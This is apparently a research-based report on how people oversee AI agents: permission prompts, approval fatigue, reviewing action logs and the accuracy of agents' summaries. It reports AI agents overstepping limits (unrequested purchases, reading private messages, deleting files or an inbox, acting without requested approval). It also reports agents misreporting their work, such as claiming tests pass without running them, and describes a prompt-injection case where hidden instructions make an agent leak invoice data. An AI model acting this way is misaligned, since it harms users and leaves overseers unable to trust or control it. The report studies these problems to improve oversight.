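Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but not which companies had agents on their organisation charts. Companies that did were larger, and their respondents were more often middle managers (43% against 30%) and used AI more. The researchers found that splitting the sample by company size, technology industry or daily AI use did not produce the same pattern, but the draft has no such check for seniority. Something other than the charts, about these firms or their managers, could therefore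 make the label matter.

It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data, because with a dozen outcomes and several ways of dividing the sample, some differences will look significant by chance. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the main outcomes and describes a plan to balance the randomised groups by field, frequency of reviewing and AI use. It does not mention organisation charts, though the full analysis plan, which is not public, might.

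The increase in requests for review is the strongest result, significant at the 1% level. The drop in detection meets the usual 5% threshold, but the shifts in responsibility are significant only at the 10% level. The split is at least reasonable, because "AI employee" is a real category only in firms that have some. The effect is plausible on this evidence but needs repeating, ideally in an experiment that recruits only from firms with agents on their org charts.

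BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in how companies organise the technology, but there is little sign that this distorted the experiment. The draft states plainly that the average effect was not significant, and the finding does not promote AI. However, BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an article by the researchers as showing that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the AI was called an employee, and omits that this applied to a minority of them. Rogelberg also presents the drop as general. A reader of either would think that renaming an agent makes managers in general worse at checking, but it made no detectable difference for most of them.

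In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability. This conflicts less with Wiles's advice than it seems to, because Wiles also wants every agent to have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, and Fuller's defined roles need not involve giving the agent a name or a place on the org chart. Assigning an owner is sensible, but neither the experiment nor the survey tested whether it restores careful checking.

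### When skipping the check is rational

The managers' divided responsibility suggests a simpler reason for poor checking than misplaced trust. Checking takes the checker's time, while most of the benefit may go to someone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, works out the consequences.

In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker knows how often the AI is right and chooses whatever is best for the worker. Once the AI has done the task, a check is worthwhile if

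e × c × (L × w − R) > T.

Here e is the chance that the AI's work is wrong, and c is the chance that the check catches the error. L is how much worse off the worker is if the task goes wrong instead of right, w is the chance that the worker gets it right when redoing it, and R is the effort of redoing it. T is the effort of the check. The left side is the average benefit of checking, and the right side is the effort it takes.

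Suppose the clerk's agent gets 3% of draft payments wrong. Opening the delivery note and comparing it with the invoice takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. Redoing a bad draft takes ten minutes and always works. An error that gets through leads to an hour of awkward phone calls for the clerk. The check saves the clerk an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × (60 − 10) = 1.2 minutes but takes three, so it makes sense for the clerk to skip it. The table changes one or two of these invented figures at a time.

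| Case | Average saving from a check, in minutes | Worth three minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of drafts wrong, an error costs the clerk 60 minutes | 1.2 | No |
| The same drafts, but counting a cost to the firm of 600 minutes | 14.2 | Yes |
| Worse agent: 10% wrong, an error costs the clerk 60 minutes | 4.0 | Yes |
| 3% wrong, an error costs the clerk 150 minutes | 3.4 | Yes |
| 3% wrong, an error costs the clerk 123 minutes | 2.7 | No |

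The first two rows show the conflict of interest between the firm and the clerk, neither of whom is making a mistake. The firm would gladly pay for three minutes of checking, but the clerk has to make the effort and receives only a small part of the benefit.

Replacing the worse agent with the better one can also let more errors through. The worse agent makes ten errors in every hundred drafts, but only two get past the clerk, who checks every draft. The better agent makes three, and all of them get past because the clerk stops checking. Huang and colleagues find a similar reversal in their model, where a more capable AI can lower the quality of some workers' output by leading them to hand over tasks they would have done better themselves.

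The last two rows connect the model to the experiment. Managers in the subgroup reduced their own share of responsibility by about 18% when the author was ALEX-3, and reducing the clerk's stake by the same proportion, as in the last row, is enough to stop this clerk checking. The experiment measured felt responsibility in points, while the model measures the stake in minutes of trouble, so the calculation only shows that a modest shift could matter. It would matter only to people who were already close to not checking, which might be one reason why a label changes only some people's behaviour.

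### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

Near the break-even point, a small difference in how well clerks catch errors can also decide whether they check at all. Suppose the clerk who loses 150 minutes to each missed error catches 73% of errors when checking. Each check saves an average of 3.07 minutes, slightly more than it takes, so the clerk checks everything. A colleague who would catch 70% would save only 2.94 minutes, slightly less than the check takes, and so checks nothing. Out of six errors a day, the first clerk lets through about 1.6 and the second lets through all six.

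Huang and colleagues claim that such jumps are a general feature of delegating to AI. In their basic model, the worker jumps between doing all the work by hand and handing it all over. The worker's benefit rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks handed over, so it is nearly always best to hand over all of them or none.

In an illustrative example, workers get 75% of tasks right by hand and an AI gets 65% right. Two workers are equally quick by hand, but with the same checking effort, one would catch 34.7% of the AI's errors and the other 35.4%. The first does every task by hand, while the second gives every task to the AI and checks the results. The second worker saves about 12% of the effort, and the share of tasks done correctly drops from 75% to 74.3%. Workers who are slow by hand and poor at checking accept whatever the AI produces, and their share of correct tasks drops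 to 65%.

A worker who switches from doing tasks by hand to handing them over and checking the results goes straight from no checking to a good deal of it. Among workers who would hand the tasks over anyway, checking effort changes more gradually in the basic model, and one who has just become good enough to benefit from checking starts by checking a little. For these workers, the effort jumps only in variants where a brief check finds almost nothing, or where most of the effort goes into starting the check. Those variants are probably closer to checking invoices, because a glance at a tidy draft will not reveal that half the goods never came, and the clerk has to find and open the delivery note before learning anything.

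The model is presented as an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how people behave. The paper does show how to fit it to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases and the AI did so in 36.8%. Together they did so in 39.5%. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught and corrected only about 9% of the AI errors that redoing the case could have fixed. The rational choice under the model was for this clinician to work without the AI, but people don't always choose the workflow that is rational in the model.

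Workers in the model never mistake correct work for an error, whereas three in ten of the managers' flags in the study by Wiles and colleagues were on correct work. False objections would make checking even less worthwhile, since each one takes time to sort out. The basic version of the model also assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is. When Huang and colleagues let workers believe that the AI was right 70% of the time instead of 65%, more of them handed over work they should have kept. A time limit had a similar effect, because some workers who would have preferred to do the task by hand no longer had time and accepted the AI's version unchecked.

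A firm can make checking worthwhile for the clerk by rewarding the check itself. In the first row of the table, a bonus worth just over 1.8 minutes would be enough to make the clerk check, and the firm would gain far more than that. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards increase checking and shrink the range of workers whose output the AI makes worse. But the firm must be able to observe the checking, and a log showing that the clerk opened a delivery note does not prove that the clerk read it. Making the check quicker avoids that problem. If the draft showed the invoice and the delivery note side by side, and comparing them took one minute instead of three, the clerk in the first row would have reason to check without a bonus.

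## People without software backgrounds approving an assistant's actions

A clerk has to answer an approval prompt, but can release a payment without opening the delivery note. Most agent products use such prompts; Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted 15 out of 21 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) set out to measure whether people without technical training answer them well.

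### A simulated day

Yan recruited US adults through an online research platform in August 2026, left out anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed the results of 113 people. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day, with email and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and travel paperwork in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

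Each participant worked with one of three designs:

- **Approving every action.** The participant clicked "Allow" or "Deny" for all 18.
- **Model screening.** An AI model had compared each action with the task beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time, ran automatically.

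All the prompts described the action in plain words, including the amount, recipient or data involved, so technical language cannot explain the participants' choices. Standing rules looked promising for people like them, who may not know what a software tool does but understand what it means to spend money or delete a file.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
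|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model screening | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They blocked about 14 points less than people with model screening, but that difference is not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed 94.1% of required actions when people approved every action, 96.9% with model screening, and also a high share with standing rules.

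Even with the best of the three designs, participants let through four in ten of the actions that nobody had asked for. They still reported feeling in control under all three, with no reliable difference between the designs. An employer who asks staff whether they feel in control of an agent will therefore learn little about how many unrequested actions they stop.

If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven required actions. Participants allowed about 2.7 of those three on average, but they also allowed about 3.2 unwanted actions, or 46% of the overreach. On these figures, asking the person was worthwhile only if an unwanted action did less than about four-fifths as much harm as a required action left undone. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to show that the model would screen this well elsewhere.

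Standing rules saved little time. They removed seven prompts, but participants spent about 31 seconds choosing the four rules, or about eight seconds per rule, which is roughly what the first group spent on each action. The total time was only about 13 seconds shorter than with approval of every action, a difference within the margin of error. The saving would grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules once.

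### Why "ask me first" protected so little

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. An "ask me first" rule leaves the decision until the action comes up, so participants were prompted about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran because a rule allowed them.

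The next table gives the share of prompts that people approved for four of the seven overreach actions.

| Action | Approving every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
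| All seven overreach actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People with standing rules blocked less overreach because of how they answered their prompts. If they had approved only 40% of them, as people who were asked about every action did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the other group.

Part of the gap could arise because people firmly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and not see that prompt, leaving more lenient people to answer it. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who didn't see the prompt would have refused, 17 of 35 people would have approved the reading of messages (49%, against 35% of the group asked to approve every action), and 19 of 35 would have approved the lounge pass (54%, against 32%). Perhaps people who had just set rules felt that the boundaries were already in place and treated the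 prompts as a formality. The experiment did not test this, and Yan leaves the cause open.

"Ask me first" was still a reasonable choice for most categories. Banning all spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport. A clerk similarly can't ban an agent from sending email altogether. The exception was private information, where both actions were overreach. "Never" would have blocked nothing useful there, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. When people set the rule, they couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach.

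Narrower rules might help people commit to a decision. A clerk could allow payments under £200 to suppliers already on file and require a prompt for everything else. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a similar system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Its user test had 16 participants, too few to establish whether such rules stop more unwanted actions.

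Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a prototype in which a model categorises software tools from their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools, many chosen for being ambiguous. A "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and blocked 4% that it should have let through. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial products in May and June 2026. They found that Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes acted without asking, in one case to create an email draft. They also found no way to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder during the session in which a user had granted it. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent. A user who only writes "ask me first" in the instructions has even less protection, as one researcher learned when an agent began deleting her inbox anyway.

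### Overreach or welcome help

Most people who saw the prompt to call the airport approved it. A traveller with an early flight might want that call. People who read a plain description of an action and approved it may simply have wanted it, in which case the 40% does not measure error.

Yan separates authorisation from preference. Authorisation depends on whether the assigned task called for the action. Preference depends on whether the person wants the assistant to do that kind of thing automatically, after asking, or never. The two can differ in either direction. The task required the airport ride, but a participant might still want the assistant to ask before spending $35. The blocking figures measure authorisation only, so they are not strictly detection rates. Someone who approved the airport call may have noticed that the task did not call for it.

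The objection explains some of the approvals, but probably not most. The pattern is the same without the airport call. People approved 32% of the remaining overreach prompts when every action needed their approval, 40% with model screening and 61% with standing rules. Yan had asked participants beforehand how the assistant should handle eight examples. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later overreach prompts were for something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

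Some of those people may have changed their minds when they saw the actual case, but the difference in wording may also have affected their answers. The earlier questions included a reminder that the user had not asked for the action, for example that the assistant would read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The prompts during the day lacked this information, so people had to remember for themselves whether an action was part of the task.

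Authorisation matters more in an office than at home. A traveller can let an assistant read their own messages, but a clerk has no right to let an agent open payroll records, even if the clerk finds this helpful for explaining an odd invoice. Yan's strict standard therefore fits office work rather well, although people might guard an employer's data more or less carefully than their own.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its figures generalize. It was a scripted simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake. Yan worked alone but registered a plan in advance. Yan also extended recruitment for the standing-rules group after the first 100 submissions, so assignment was not fully random. Among the 94 eligible people from the first phase, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them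 had standing rules. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which feature caused the differences in results. The finding that people approved a good deal of overreach under every design is better supported than the ranking of the three designs.

### What repetition does to approval

Eighteen prompts in one sitting are too few to show how people respond after months of prompts. Researchers use "approval fatigue" to mean the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. Most of the evidence for it comes from people who build or test software, since they have used agents the longest.

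*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's August announcement about its coding agent, reports the largest test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work through a coding session and, at one point, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate held steady throughout the session.

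Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with its own automatic check, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The decline over a session is also weaker evidence than it looks unless Anthropic placed the dangerous command at random, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, the professional testers refused much less often than Yan's untrained participants. One likely reason is that each tester saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, whereas seven in 18 actions in Yan's simulation were overreach. Radiologists and screeners also miss the most when what they are looking for is rare.

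Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence that they approve carelessly, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users do treat whole plans differently from single permissions, and reject 39% of the plans.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others blamed deadlines. Such self-reports probably understate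 carelessness. They also show that attention is selective, because 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

That is a sensible way to decide which actions need a person's attention on a programmer's machine, where almost everyone surveyed was more willing to let an agent read than write. It would work less well in an office, because an agent that only reads can still open a personnel file.

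*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The way users review actions was a factor in 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt gave too little information to decide in 31, with some reports involving both problems. The reports don't show how common such accidents are, because nobody files one when a prompt works, but they do show that fatigue is only part of the problem. In one example, the user asked the agent to replace a single word in a file. The agent's prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked for the file, made the change and searched the result, which even an alert office worker could not have judged. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future.

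Experience changes how people supervise as well as how carefully they do it. According to Anthropic data from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also warns, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the rise in sessions without manual approval may come from users changing a default setting they never liked. Neither trend measures whether users interrupt at the right moments.

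According to newer figures in the August announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some commands. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Yan's participants, by contrast, hardly ever chose to allow a whole category. The two groups differ in expertise, but also in how many prompts they had faced. "Ask me first" is a much greater burden at 11 prompts an hour than at 11 prompts in total. An office that relies on staff to keep choosing it should expect many of them to stop.

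Software companies are moving away from constant prompts. In October Anthropic announced that its automatic check would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, with larger organisations to follow. The check blocks risky actions, leaves Claude to look for another way, and asks the user only in some cases, whereas the screening in Yan's experiment passed every doubtful action to the person. Anthropic's approach removes many of the prompts that people answer badly, but it also gives clerks fewer chances to see what the agent is doing.

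### Prompts that show consequences

If prompts remain for the actions that matter most, they could at least give people more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the clerk's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, a trick known as prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

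Their alternative prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the earlier steps: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. The prompt does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

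| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

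Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last step, from a log to a stated consequence, lowered unsafe approvals by about 8 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, stating the consequence did not help, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Describing an action in plain words, as Yan's prompts did, is apparently not enough, and people also need to see what they originally asked for.

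A better prompt takes longer to read. In the earlier example, the clerk's agent took 200 actions a day and got six wrong. If the rates in the table held there, the clerk would catch 2.7 of the six with the short description and 4.5 with the consequence prompt. With the consequence prompt, the clerk would also stop about 11 more good actions and spend nearly two hours a day on prompts instead of just under one. The real gain would probably be smaller, since half the requests in the test were unsafe and people check more carefully when they expect problems. Consequence prompts make most sense for a few kinds of action, such as payments to new accounts or files leaving the firm.

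The statements also have to be right, but the volunteers saw only accurate ones. In a separate test, the software that produces the statements recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but mistaken statement could make people less careful, and that this still needs to be tested with deliberately wrong statements.

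People could review the consequences of an action afterwards if software can reverse it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of what it altered, deleted or renamed. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents that could inspect and undo their own changes repaired the damage in eight. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to reject. The system still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files, because it can't undo an agent reading a password.

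Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether an action can be undone. An office could do much of this with ordinary tools, by holding outgoing email for ten minutes or payments until the end of the day. The clerk's agent could then correct a supplier's postal address without asking, and prompt the clerk only for changes to bank details.

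## Finding mistakes in the record an agent leaves

If an agent asks for approval less often, its supervisor has to find more of its mistakes afterwards, in the finished work and the action record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three linked studies at Microsoft Research that tested how well people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

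They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its action record contains the plan, each action with a short reason, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Clicking an action shows the matching screenshot.

### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the combined work of the person and the agent. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium price comparisons were wrong.

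The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits a year. The arithmetic is easy with all the prices, but in six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Each dollar of error in one child's ticket changes the result by four dollars, but the final figure looks as definite as one based on real prices.

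The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

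Even when people read the record, it did not always help them find mistakes. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. Many participants concentrated on the final answer and looked further only if something seemed wrong. Others noticed a problem but did not act on it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

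Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough". Others added dishes after seeing the menu or asked for a different format. The researchers adjusted their marking to follow these changes, so shifting standards do not explain the high failure rate. People often learn what they want by seeing what is available, but a flexible standard also makes it easy to accept a poor result. An accounts clerk has less freedom to change the standard than a manager who has asked for a market summary, because company rules fix what the firm should pay.

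The agent's own assumptions varied too. It consistently treated the family as Washington residents when pricing the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, but as non-residents when pricing the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Someone who had learned from the museum task that the agent used resident prices would have been wrong about the aquarium.

### Flowchart, citations and specification

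Participants found the record long and repetitive. Salerno and colleagues heard similar complaints from software practitioners, some of whom skip an agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it. One said that following the reasoning closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays, all linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

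- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the evidence.
- The specification lists requirements, which must be true for the answer to be right, and assumptions, which are choices the agent made where the task left room. One assumption was that a family buying museum membership would not bring guests.

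Participants used each display to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong. They could respond "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and could still open the full record.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Average time on a wrong answer | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds | 100% |

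Participants detected the most mistakes with the specification, but the detection rates for the three displays are based on only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display had its own set of questions, and the specification's questions may have been easier. People also spent almost two minutes longer on a wrong answer with the specification than with the flowchart, and opened the full record more often, which could explain some of the difference. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which display works best, and the participants' reasons for their mistakes are more useful.

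### Why a reasonable process persuades

The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This is often a fair way to judge a colleague, who will usually read the delivery note properly if they know to check it, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent reached the right website but did not scroll down to the appetiser section. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found a price or estimated it.

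The mere presence of evidence also persuaded people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Another pointed out that citations lead readers along the agent's own path and do not help them check other sources. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 paper on AI explanations, likewise notes that users often judge reasoning by how plausible it looks on the surface.

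A list of requirements sets out what the result must satisfy, so something the agent never did can appear as an unticked item, whereas a record of the agent's steps has no entry for a step it left out. Listing assumptions helps in a similar way, by identifying choices that would otherwise look like routine actions. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

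Invoices suit this approach because the firm can write one list of requirements for all of them. The purchase order must exist, the delivery note must cover every item, the bank details must match those on file, and the firm must not have already paid for the same goods. One of the agent's assumptions might be that two part-deliveries make up one complete order.

Some participants found the specification hard to follow without the order of events. Its ticks can also be wrong. The researchers prepared the displays by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false, so a clerk who relied on the ticks would be trusting the agent's account of its own work.

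### Faster checking, but no more errors found

The third study tested an interface that combined the full record with requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement showed the relevant step and screenshot, and symbols marked whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

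Like Vaccaro and colleagues, they reported the results as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary record and 230 with the combined interface. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The result is written as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

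| Measure | Ordinary record | Combined interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Share of all judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the combined interface because participants raised fewer false alarms. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the combined interface. The published averages imply that they detected the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24 (54%).

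The change in confidence could matter more in an office. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the combined interface, they were about equally confident either way (4.7 and 4.8). A manager using the ordinary record could send any approval the reviewer felt unsure about to a second reader, but with the combined interface this would not have picked out the errors.

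Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to participants' false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Someone who has confirmed several correct sums understandably feels surer of the whole answer.

These results are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on participants' confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the intervals for time and accuracy are consistent with no effect. The confidence estimate is based on 22 judgments from at most 12 people, and the calculation treats those judgments as independent. Participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

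The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, both much weaker than current models. Better agents should make fewer of these mistakes, but people may then miss a larger share of the rest. The participants knew more about agents than most clerks do, but less about aquarium prices than clerks would know about their own invoices.

Other studies do not consistently find that explanations raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in decisions made with AI advice did not differ significantly whether they saw one type of explanation, another type, or none. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual displays of a model's reasoning with the raw text. Accuracy and confidence were similar, although some participants said the displays made them feel surer. The questions were easy, so accuracy had little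 room to improve.

### What an agent's own summary leaves out

A busy supervisor may read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims about them. On average, the messages referred to about one action in eleven.

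A summary has to leave most things out, but the claims it does make should have support in the log. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as tests passing, and the log did not always contain an action that could have established them. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. The two researchers checked 99 of the harder claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. That sample left out the claims that were easiest to match, so it does not give an error rate for summaries as a whole.

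The messages also tended to follow the agent's original plan when the work had departed from it. Suppose the clerk's agent plans to open the order, open the delivery note and draft a payment, but skips the delivery note. Its summary lists checking the delivery note and drafting the payment. Both items match the plan, but only the payment matches the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtract the share of items that match the log from the share that match the plan, which gives 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the summary is closer to the plan than to what happened.

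The median score was zero, so summaries did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose strongly as the work moved further from the plan, and was about 0.77 higher in sessions that did not follow it at all than in those that followed it completely. This suggests that a summary is a poor guide to the agent's steps when the agent has changed course. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and does not show that the summaries were false. Changing course did not predict whether developers later altered the agent's code, so it was not a sign of bad work.

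Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking outcomes that have no such action. In the clerk's case, "delivery confirmed" would link to the delivery note, and the display would flag the claim if the agent never opened a note. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that agents finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, which would let a clerk compare related payments. Neither paper tested whether its proposal helps people find more errors.

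### Tests with less technical people

Later tests of review displays are also small. *AgentGUI* (2026), for example, had eight participants look up information in agents' records. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) is the most relevant to office staff because half of its 14 university participants came from fields outside computing and engineering, including business and law. Eight of the 14 did not use agents.

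Zhang and colleagues first examined 96 web tasks and found that only about three of an agent's twelve steps mattered for checking its answer. Their tool, HANSEL, uses an AI model to pick out the web pages behind the answer and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user could see the wrong location in the search box and correct it there.

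Participants checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answer they thought was right. They succeeded in 46 of 56 attempts with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with an ordinary display of the answer, source links and steps. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, and felt easier with HANSEL. As in the Microsoft study, the gain in speed was clearer than the gain in accuracy. In a separate test, HANSEL missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so a clerk using a similar tool would still need access to the full record.

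A larger experiment tested people who could not check the answers themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
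|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

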